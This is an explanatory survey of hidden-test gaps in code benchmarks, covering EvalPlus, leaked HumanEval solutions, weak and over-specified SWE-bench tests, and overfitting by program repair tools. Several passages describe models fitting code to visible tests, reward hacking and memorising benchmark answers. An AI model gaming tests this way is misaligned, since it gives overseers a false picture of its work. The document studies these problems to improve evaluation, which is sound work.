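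Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's compiler tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents that had worked on the SpecBench task was 55 points. Almost all of the compiler's failures were on tests that require it to reject invalid programs, such as one with a `break` outside a loop. The compiler's developers had used a test suite that contained only valid programs.

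Zhao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking against that other suite, but the compiler cannot have been fitted to SpecBench's visible tests, so the 14.5-point gap is a baseline for this benchmark. It is probably an underestimate, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite the compiler's developers had used, and the compiler passes all of those. Without them, the gap would be about 31 points.

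Cole and colleagues compared the agents' gap with that of fixed designs on a task to find cheaper designs for concrete buildings. The agents' gap was 10.7 points larger than that of the best known designs (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 18.7). About half of the excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

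## Adding tests to weak benchmarks: EvalPlus

A lot of wrong code can pass a weak test suite even if the solver never saw the tests. HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python functions, are well-known cases. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure OpenAI's Codex model. They wrote its 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which contained solutions to many existing problems. The solver receives the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. An average of 7.7 tests per problem then check whether its code is correct.

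MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 problems with three tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) describes one that asks for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a letter from a string. No test uses a string with more than two copies of the letter, and every program the paper's best model wrote for this problem passed by deleting all the copies. The researchers then wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems. The model had solved 33 of these under the original tests but only 29 with the harder tests added, so about 12% of its apparent successes were wrong.

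### How EvalPlus adds tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that automatically writes harder tests. EvalPlus added such tests to HumanEval to create the benchmark HumanEval+.

The main example in the EvalPlus paper is HumanEval's problem 58, a function called `common` that should return the distinct elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program found the shared elements and sorted them, but its last line converted the sorted list to a set, which does not preserve order in Python. The correct answers to the original tests shown in the paper are an empty list, [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. The program passed because standard Python happens to list a small set of numbers below 8 in ascending order.

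EvalPlus starts by asking ChatGPT for about 30 *seed inputs* per problem. The prompt contains the reference solution, some of the existing test inputs and an instruction to find difficult cases. ChatGPT can use the reference solution to identify cases that need special treatment. It can also write inputs that meet conditions random generation would rarely satisfy, such as being a palindrome.

ChatGPT was too slow and expensive to write all the tests, so EvalPlus makes the rest by *type-aware mutation*. It picks an input at random and makes a small change that suits the type of data. It changes a number by 1, removes or repeats an item in a list, or cuts a piece out of a string. For `common`, one change turns the list [5, 8, 1] into [6, 8, 1]. EvalPlus adds the result to the pool of inputs, where it can be picked and changed again, and repeats this until it has about 1,000 new inputs for the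 problem.

The leap-year function shows why the seeds matter. Starting from 2024, a few one-year steps reach 2022 and 2028, which expose programs D and C. Program B fails only on century years such as 1900, which is more than a hundred steps away, so it would probably pass the tests unless ChatGPT had suggested such a year as a seed.

Some of the new inputs make no sense for the function. Liu and colleagues therefore gave 83 of the 164 problems *input contracts*, which are conditions such as `assert n > 0` that a valid input must meet. EvalPlus discards any input that breaks the contract. Otherwise, some of the new tests would require specific behavior that the problem doesn't define.

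EvalPlus then runs the reference solution and the solver's code on each input and compares the outputs, a method known as *differential testing*. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the reference solution for `common` returns [1, 6, 8] and ChatGPT's program returns [8, 1, 6], so the program fails. The solver's code must also finish within 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer.

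The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1, about 80-fold. (The 9.6 is higher than Chen and colleagues' figure because Liu and colleagues counted each random check in four problems as a separate test.) Most of the new tests are redundant, and a reduced suite with 16.1 tests per problem catches nearly as much wrong code. To build it, EvalPlus looks for a small set of tests that together

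- run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs;
- catch every deliberately broken copy of the reference solution that the full suite catches;
- catch every wrong program by other models that the full suite catches.

GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the problems under the original tests, 76.2% under the full augmented suite and 78.0% under the reduced one. It scored 86.0% on tests chosen only to cover the branches of the correct code, and 78.7% on tests chosen only to catch other models' wrong programs. Choosing tests based on other models' mistakes therefore exposed many more of GPT-4's errors than choosing them for branch coverage.

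### What the new tests changed

The usual score on these benchmarks is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k programs written for a problem passes all its tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs for each problem, counting the number c that pass, and averaging 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) over all the problems. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For example, if 20 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

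Liu and colleagues tested 26 models. The table shows how many of the 164 problems five of these models each solved. The models wrote one program per problem using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text.

| Model | Solved, HumanEval | Solved, HumanEval+ | Drop (points) | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 12.2 | 13.8% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 9.8 | 13.3% |
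| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 8.5 | 11.7% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 4.3 | 6.0% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 26 | 20 | 3.7 | 23.1% |

GPT-4 lost the most percentage points, but InCoder, a much weaker model, lost the largest share of its passes. The paper's headline figure, a fall in pass@k of up to 28.9%, is also a relative fall, not one in percentage points.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the new tests changed the ranking. WizardCoder and Phind, two open models, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but overtook it on HumanEval+. But WizardCoder's lead on HumanEval+ is only two problems, which is well within the noise when each model gives one answer per problem. When the models wrote many programs per problem, Phind ranked first, ChatGPT second and WizardCoder third on both benchmarks, by both pass@1 and pass@10. On pass@100, WizardCoder was slightly ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval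 but behind it on HumanEval+, the opposite of the change Liu and colleagues emphasise.

The new tests also exposed mistakes in HumanEval itself. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of the 164 reference solutions: ten had wrong logic, five missed edge cases and three were too slow. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid. For months with 30 days, it rejected a date if

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

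Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so this condition rejects the 31st of any month, including 31 December. None of the original tests revealed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions for HumanEval+, because checking against a faulty one would have marked correct code as wrong.

### Whether a drop shows fitting to the tests

According to EvalPlus's project page, a large drop in pass rate under the added tests means a model's code "tends to be fragile". On HumanEval, the drop is not evidence that the model fitted its code to the original tests, because it never saw them. ChatGPT's mistake in `common` is an ordinary bug that weak tests missed. HumanEval and HumanEval+ act as visible and hidden suites only when someone uses the original tests to select code, as Stroebl and colleagues did in their resampling experiments.

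On MBPP, the solver does see the tests. Austin and colleagues included all three in the prompt, and *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) describes an evaluation that still does so. A drop between MBPP and its augmented version can therefore come partly from code fitted to the tests. Austin and colleagues found one clear case, in a problem about recognising Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on). The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a function meant to return true for 383 and false for everything else, like program C in the leap-year task.

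They considered such cases rare. Their largest model solved 55.2% of problems with one test in the prompt and 58.4% with all three, which suggests it made little use of the extra tests. The model that deleted every copy of a letter was also given the tests, but its program applied a general rule that was wrong.

### Leaked problems and solutions

A model evaluated on HumanEval could still have fitted its code to the tests if its training data included the tests or solutions that pass them. The benchmark's developers made this more likely by publishing it on GitHub. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) cites two 2024 studies which found that many language models had been trained on a large portion of the HumanEval and MBPP solutions, or on similar code.

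*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Some recited other HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, none of which were in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also reproduced a typing error, "examble". The table shows how much each model recited, alongside its scores.

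| Base model | HumanEval problems recited with solution | HumanEval score | HumanEval+ score | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 70.7% | 5.6 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7% | 77.7% | 11.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 84.6% | 14.2 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 15.2 |

The two models that recited the most had the largest drops, but Hy3-preview recited the least and still lost 11 points. The size of a drop is therefore not enough to determine whether leaked solutions or weak tests caused it.

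Leaked solutions can cause a drop because some of them are wrong. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) reports that 21 of HumanEval's original reference solutions fail the HumanEval+ tests. A model that had memorised all 164 original solutions would score 100% on HumanEval and 87.2% on HumanEval+, not far from ERNIE's results. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions, but the corrected solution for only 6.1%, which suggests it had learned the original solutions.

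Researchers could confirm this by checking which inputs the code fails on. One program that rejects 31 December might contain an independent mistake, but a model that repeated the original error on most of the 21 problems would almost certainly be copying. Recitation is also strong evidence of a leak, though a model that recites nothing may still have seen the problems.

Another check is to change the task so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a test on 89 larger programming tasks. On versions with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the fall may be because the altered tasks are harder, so a fair comparison would need a solver that had never seen the originals.

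A model may also mention requirements that appear only in the hidden tests. According to an AI judge, Kimi-K3.1-Pro did this while working on nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents, compared with one for its predecessor. In a separate probe, the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach. It gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task specified none. A model that knows music theory might guess some of these ranges, so exact and unusual details are better evidence than conventional ones.

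### HumanEval+ and MBPP+ today

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the best solved 78.0% of HumanEval+, slightly more than GPT-4 had in 2023. The other three scored between 34.1% and 71.3%, so the benchmark still distinguishes between small models. The four models scored between 46.0% and 71.2% on MBPP+, the augmented version of MBPP.

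Some other benchmarks also use the augmented tests. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), which measures how well models revise code over a conversation, grades the results with EvalPlus. The problems are too simple for some purposes, however. For *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), Haeri and Ghelichi wrote their own tasks to study missing input checks and similar omissions, because benchmarks like HumanEval+ rarely contain such faults.

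The augmented suites have also needed many corrections. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus* lists repeated changes to HumanEval+'s contracts, tests and reference solutions. MBPP+ started with 399 hand-checked problems and an average of 108.5 tests each, up from 3.1. In April 2024 its developers removed 21 broken problems, which had caused some of the earlier failures, and expected scores to rise by about 4 points as a result.

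Adding tests also doesn't address leaked problems, because HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval. According to the EvalPlus leaderboard, model developers are responsible for avoiding contamination, and outsiders cannot rule it out for models trained on undisclosed data.

### Stronger tests for programming contests

Programming contests, unlike HumanEval, have large numbers of human submissions that an official judge has already marked right or wrong. Researchers can use these submissions to check whether new tests accept wrong code or reject correct code. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents write new tests for an existing collection of contest problems, and checked the tests' accuracy against 1.72 million marked submissions. They also found that models trained by reinforcement learning did considerably better when the tests were better.

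*AutoCode* (2025) applies a similar check to 720 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces, with 33 programs by different language models for each, or 23,760 in all. Its false positive rate is the share of programs officially judged wrong that the new tests accept. This measures a suite's weakness more directly than the drop on HumanEval+ does, because that drop also depends on how many wrong programs the models wrote.

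*AetherCode* (2025) argues that random mutation, as in EvalPlus, produces much weaker tests than contest experts do. Its own tests had to classify every program in a large collection correctly, but they may still miss a new solver's mistakes if no program in the collection made them.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an agent to attack individual programs, as contestants do when they search for an input that breaks a rival's solution. The agent reads the code and designs inputs to target its weaknesses. Before judging any program, it also tests its own tools for validating inputs and checking answers. Tests aimed at individual programs are good at finding hidden bugs, but they can distort comparisons between models. If the evaluator adds tests because they break one model's programs, that model will look worse than another whose programs were not attacked.

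## Hidden tests in repository benchmarks that accept wrong code or reject right code

The hidden tests in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks come from real software projects, but many are as weak as HumanEval's original tests and accept wrong code. Some also reject code that does everything the task asked for.

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests wanted to check their own *patch*, or edit to the code, and had no reason to consider how someone else might fix the same problem differently or incorrectly. Most research on hidden tests that accept wrong code or reject right code concerns SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's screened subset of 500 tasks.

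### Wrong patches that pass

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined patches by three AI systems that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another test file covers and still pass. The researchers first ran all of each project's existing tests, and 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the systems' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

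They then looked for faults that the developers' tests had missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the AI system's patch and the developers' own patch (the *reference fix*) and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the patches.

One of these patches was for SymPy. Creating a point in the plane with automatic evaluation switched off crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even though there were none. The AI system's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the crash but also allowed points that did have an imaginary coordinate, which the reference fix still rejected.

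A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. So Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand, and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. The resulting overstatement of scores is given as 6.2 points in the paper's abstract and 6.4 in its introduction. Both figures are approximate, because with a sample of 77 the share of incorrect patches could easily be ten points higher or lower.

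In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the whole benchmark in two stages. In the first stage, a language model reads the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the reference fix, such as the wording of an error message. Next, a program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect, or are affected by, the lines the fix changed. If the tests don't yet run some of those lines, the model writes tests that do.

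A test can run a line of code without checking its result, so the second stage looks for wrong patches that the enlarged suite would still accept. The model writes *mutants*, variants of the reference fix that pass the original tests but are meant to contain a subtle fault. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference fix. If a faulty mutant passes the enlarged suite, the model writes a test to catch it. If a mutant is equivalent to the reference fix but fails, the suite is too strict, and the model loosens the test responsible.

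Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 highest-scoring systems on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), and scores fell by an average of 14.56 points. The top system, the agent TRAE running on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. UTBoost, an earlier project that added tests to the same benchmark, rejected patches on only 10 tasks and lowered scores by an average of 0.70 points.

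Most of the drop came from the first tests the model wrote, which lowered scores by 10.34 points. Covering the missed lines raised the drop to 11.30 points, and using the mutants raised it to 14.56.

### Whether the stronger tests are fair

The new suite rejects a fifth of the patches that used to pass, but a rejected patch is not necessarily wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and corrected those for 53 tasks, which still required details of the reference fix that a correct patch might not share. The results depend quite heavily on these corrections. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 and the average drop in scores from 14.56 to 11.22 points.

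The paper's main example shows how hard these judgements can be. The task, from a Django issue, was to make the framework pass the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the reference fix converts the password with `str()`. The original test tried only the password "secret", and 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a non-string password, such as an integer, and all 25 fail. They would crash on such a password, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, never mentions one, so another reviewer might call the new test over-specified.

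Wang and colleagues were more cautious and counted a patch as wrong only when a person was certain it was wrong. Counting every patch that behaved differently from the reference fix would have raised their estimate from 11.0% to 29.6%. The 19.78% from SWE-ABS lies between the two, although the studies also covered different AI systems.

Hiding the reference fix from whoever writes new tests can make those tests fairer. In *TestJack* (2026), the agent that writes extra tests sees the task description, the repository and the existing tests, but no solution. A separate program then runs the new tests on a valid implementation and reports any failures to the agent for repair. The agent therefore can't copy details from the solution, but repairing the tests until one implementation passes could still fit them to that implementation.

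Evaluators can also tell the solver about the extra requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gives models constraints that a code reviewer might impose and tests compliance separately. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the ordinary functional tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) failed the constraint tests. These rejections are easier to defend because the models had been told the requirements.

Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of mistake. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. They link these mistakes to training that rewards models for passing tests, which they write encourages agents to "teach to the test". The patches are weak evidence for that link, because the agents had no access to the hidden tests, and people who have never been trained on test results also miss edge cases.

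### A correct patch with the wrong name

An example from OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how a hidden test can reject correct code. The Python project pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user reported that it ignored type hints, the annotations that state what type a value should have. Given this line, the diagram should show that `a` is a string:

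`def __init__(self, a: str = None)`

The developers' fix read the hint with a new function, which they named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention a function of that name.

Suppose a solver puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, connects it to the rest of pyreverse, and confirms that the diagram now shows the type. The patch resolves the issue. But the hidden test file contains this line:

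`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

Python must run this line before any test in the file. It can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error, so every test in the file counts as failed, although none has checked a diagram.

If the solver had passed ten visible tests that checked only the diagrams, and had failed ten more in the hidden file, the gap would be 100 points. A table of memorised answers could produce the same gap. If a visible test had also imported `get_annotation`, the solver would have learned the name and could have used it.

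For *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) wrote a program that finds every name, file path and fixed value that a test depends on and checks whether the task description provides it. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of the 98 graded milestones had a test that relied on a name or path that the description neither stated nor implied. Across 35 published runs, build units (groups of files that compile together) with such a test failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

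Some of that difference could arise because the affected units are harder in other ways. Ding's second experiment avoids this problem by starting from the reference solution, which is known to be correct. When Ding withheld one hidden name from it, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

Removing the affected tests changed the ranking of agents on SWE-Milestone only a little, but it changed their scores on individual repositories. Ding also found that the problem depends on how a benchmark's developers write the task descriptions. It affected a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks that use release notes or language-model summaries as task descriptions, but almost none where the developers had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

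A missing name can also be the solver's own fault. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents build software features in stages, and hidden tests grade each stage. Of 1,304 stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, 236 failed because the hidden tests would not compile, and the agent's code was nearly always the cause. Most of these failures came from mismatches such as missing names and wrong parameter types. Of the missing names, 44.1% were in the specification for that stage, another 30.5% were in the specification for an earlier stage, and about a quarter were in neither.

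The simplest fix is to tell the solver the names that the tests need, but this can also give away the design of the solution. SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, discloses an average of 17.2 names per task. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) selects only the names that connect the tests to the solution, an average of 1.2 per task, and the model it tested on SWE-bench Pro solved only slightly fewer tasks with this shorter list. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) had some task descriptions that revealed too much, and removed hints about the implementation from 56 of its 202 tasks.

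### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For its audit, published in February 2026, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

- 35.5% had "narrow" tests, which required particular details of the implementation, as in the pylint example;
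- 18.8% had "wide" tests, which checked for functions that the description didn't mention;
- 5.1% had other faults.

A SymPy task is an example of what OpenAI calls a wide test. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and its tests cover all three, but the task description contains only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

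The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that it can't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If OpenAI's reviewers were right about them, this is the minimum for the whole benchmark, since some of the 362 unaudited tasks may be faulty too.

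OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the information given, a model could score above 83.6% only by guessing or remembering the missing details. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

When a hidden test requires something the solver had no legitimate way of knowing, a pass is more suspicious than a failure, because some models seem to remember such details from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found evidence that models succeed more often on problems they saw in training because they know things that the description leaves out.

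### Detecting over-specified tests automatically

Having six engineers review every task is expensive. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses two language models instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model reads a task's specification and its new tests, then judges on a scale from 1 to 4 whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write without seeing the tests or the original fix. A score of 3 or 4 means that some correct fixes would fail. The researchers flag a task as over-specified only if both models give it at least a 3.

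They measured the panel's accuracy on tasks whose status was already fairly clear. The panel flagged 100 of the 112 tasks (89%) that human reviewers had identified as over-specified. It also flagged 4 of the 94 tasks (4%) that reviewers had approved and that nearly all the leading systems had solved with differing patches. Its accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

The panel flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The Pro figure is less certain because the researchers had no set of sound Pro tasks for measuring false alarms.

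On Verified, an average of 31% of the top 30 systems solved each flagged task, compared with 88% for unflagged tasks. Harder tasks tend to have more over-specified tests, which explains part of the difference. Among tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, the figures were still 41% and 93%.

A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 relax the tests on the flagged tasks, loosening only what the specification leaves open. The relaxed tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the reference fix and any patches that had passed before. The researchers then ran the relaxed tests on 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of new behaviour, and 61% passed.

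Loosening a test is likely to let more patches through even if the test was fair. As a control, the researchers had the model loosen one requirement on each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the 417 patches that had previously failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and the rate on the other 74 was 8%. The researchers inspected some of the newly accepted patches on those five tasks. On four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests were accepting wrong code.

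In another comparison, the model received the same instructions for flagged and unflagged tasks, without the judges' comments, and could leave the tests unchanged. It changed no tests on the 79 unflagged tasks. It relaxed the tests on 82 of the 108 flagged tasks that had failed patches to regrade, and 49% of those patches passed. The model was also one of the two judges, which weakens this confirmation.

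One pylint issue was a request to stop storing the program's data in the user's home directory, and it cited a standard that recommends `~/.local/share/`. The hidden test requires the cache directory, and none of the top 30 systems passed it. All 30 passed the relaxed test, but that test was too lenient, since it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to use.

Another flagged task seems to be the Django issue that Ahmed and colleagues used to illustrate test overfitting, in which the administration pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation. The hidden test includes a dictionary that JSON cannot represent and requires Django to display it as Python text. The issue suggests calling a particular method, but a fix that does so raises an error on that dictionary. When Aggarwal and Hu removed this case, all 20 patches they regraded passed. The AI-written fix in Ahmed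 and colleagues' example failed on the same kind of value, so it may have been a reasonable fix that the test wrongly rejected.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro today

Correcting for weak tests lowers the scores on SWE-bench Verified, and correcting for over-specified tests raises them. Yu and colleagues regraded patches from the leading systems, as did Aggarwal and Hu. The table shows the five systems that led the leaderboard in Yu and colleagues' study.

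| System | Original score | With stronger tests | With relaxed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| EPAM AI/Run, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 83.8% |

TRAE ranks fifth of 30 with the stronger tests and first with the relaxed ones. Neither column gives true scores, because the third depends on how fair the added tests are, and the last counts every patch that passed a relaxed test as correct, which Aggarwal and Hu call an upper bound. But the 25.6-point gap between TRAE's two results is far larger than the 2.4 points that originally separated the five systems.

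OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, after the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% of the tasks broken. A separate review by engineers found 34.1% broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

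The engineers and the automated review disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the automated review did so in 4.1%. SWE-ABS suggests that even 9.4% may be too low. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, its stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on Verified.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revises the benchmark, repairing 119 tasks whose tests had unstated requirements and discarding another 22. Of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests, it repairs one and discards the rest. One discarded task required adding a cache, but its tests would accept one that never stored or returned anything. An unstated requirement is often easy to fix by adding a sentence to the description, but a weak suite needs new tests, which may themselves be unfair.

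In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. This would include the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is still useful for research on testing, because many of the systems on its leaderboard have public patches that researchers can regrade.

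### What faulty hidden tests do to a gap

Suppose 100 programs have passed all their visible tests, and 20 of them are wrong. With perfect hidden tests, only those 20 would fail, so the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates would be 20 percentage points. If the hidden tests miss half of the wrong programs, only 10 fail and the gap shrinks to 10 points. If they catch every wrong program but also reject a quarter of the right ones, 40 fail and the gap grows to 40 points.

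More generally, let w be the share of these programs that are wrong, a the share of wrong programs that the hidden tests accept, and r the share of right programs that they reject. The share that fails, called the conditional failure rate earlier, is

w(1 − a) + (1 − w)r

The two kinds of error can cancel out in the failure rate. If w is 20%, a is 50% and r is 12.5%, then out of 100 programs, the hidden tests fail 10 wrong ones and 10 right ones. The failure rate is 20%, the same as with perfect tests, but half of the programs that fail are correct.

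As solvers improve, the gap shrinks, but faulty tests account for a larger share of it. With the same hidden tests and only 2% of programs wrong, about 13% of programs fail, and more than nine in ten of those are correct. The tasks that the strongest models still fail are therefore a good place to look for faulty tests, as OpenAI did.

The effect of an over-specified test on the gap in average pass rates also depends on how the test fails. A program that words an error message differently from what a test expects fails only that test. But if the test file imports a name the solver was not told, and the solver chose a different one, every test in the file fails. The number of hidden tests a program fails can therefore be misleading, because a program that fails all of them may be correct apart from one name.

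None of these quantities depends on the solver's intentions. Wrong code counts towards w whether it results from deliberate gaming or an honest mistake, and r counts only correct programs.

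## Search, revision and training against visible tests

Any process that keeps code because it passes the visible tests can create a gap between visible and hidden pass rates, even if nothing in the process has intentions. Researchers saw this in automatic program repair years before language models could write useful code. A repair program receives faulty code and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It edits the code and reruns the tests after each edit until they all pass.

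### Random edits to student homework

Smith, Barr and colleagues studied two repair programs, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). GenProg starts with many random edits to the code that the failing tests run. Each edit deletes some code or copies some in from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg favours the edits that pass more tests, combines and alters them, and repeats the cycle. TrpAutoRepair tries random edits one at a time. Neither has a description of the task or any representation of a grader, so the tests are their only information about what the code should do.

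The faulty code came from an introductory programming course in which students wrote six short programs in C. For each program, the instructor wrote a suite of 6 to 9 tests from the requirements, and the researchers used a tool called KLEE to generate a second suite of 6 to 10 tests that together ran every branch of the instructor's solution.

In the main experiment, the instructor's tests were visible and the KLEE tests were hidden. Each repair program tried to fix 778 faulty submissions using a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the visible tests, with 20 attempts at each combination. GenProg found a patch that passed its visible tests in 25.9% of attempts, and TrpAutoRepair did so in 31.1%. For both programs, the median patch passed 75.0% of the hidden tests, a gap of 25 points.

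Part of this gap may come from bugs that were already in the submissions and that the visible tests missed, so comparing each patch with the unrepaired code is more informative. When a submission already passed most of its tests, the patches were at least as likely to break hidden tests as to fix them. Patches made with more of the visible tests passed more of the hidden ones, but the effect was not large.

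One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's function returned nothing for inputs such as 8, 2, 6, where the third number is the median and the first is larger than the second. For this example the researchers swapped the suites, so GenProg could run the six KLEE tests and the instructor's seven were hidden. One of GenProg's patches added this rule:

`if (n2 < n1) return n3;`

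The patch also removed a condition that had handled some of these inputs correctly. The patched code now gives the right answer for 8, 2, 6, but returns 8 for the input 6, 2, 8 and 2 for the input 8, 6, 2. Only one of the six visible tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. The student's original code passed five of the six visible tests and six of the seven hidden ones, a gap of about −2 percentage points. The patched code passes all six visible tests and five of the hidden ones, a gap of 29 percentage points.

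GenProg also found a patch that gives the right median for every input, using the same visible tests and a different random seed. Both patches passed every visible test, so GenProg had no basis for selecting the correct one.

Smith and colleagues took a majority vote among at least three patches for the same bug, which would remove many of the errors if the patches made unrelated mistakes. When the instructor's tests were visible, voting brought no significant improvement because the patches were too similar. Trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest edit that still worked didn't help either.

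The students also overfitted. They could submit their homework as often as they liked before the deadline, and an automatic grader told them how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not what the tests were. Their final programs often failed some of the KLEE tests, and their hidden pass rates did not differ significantly from those of the repair programs. Unlike the repair programs, the students had a motive to satisfy the grader, because their grades depended on the number of tests passed. The similar results show that a hidden pass rate is weak evidence of motive.

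### Passing by deleting the feature

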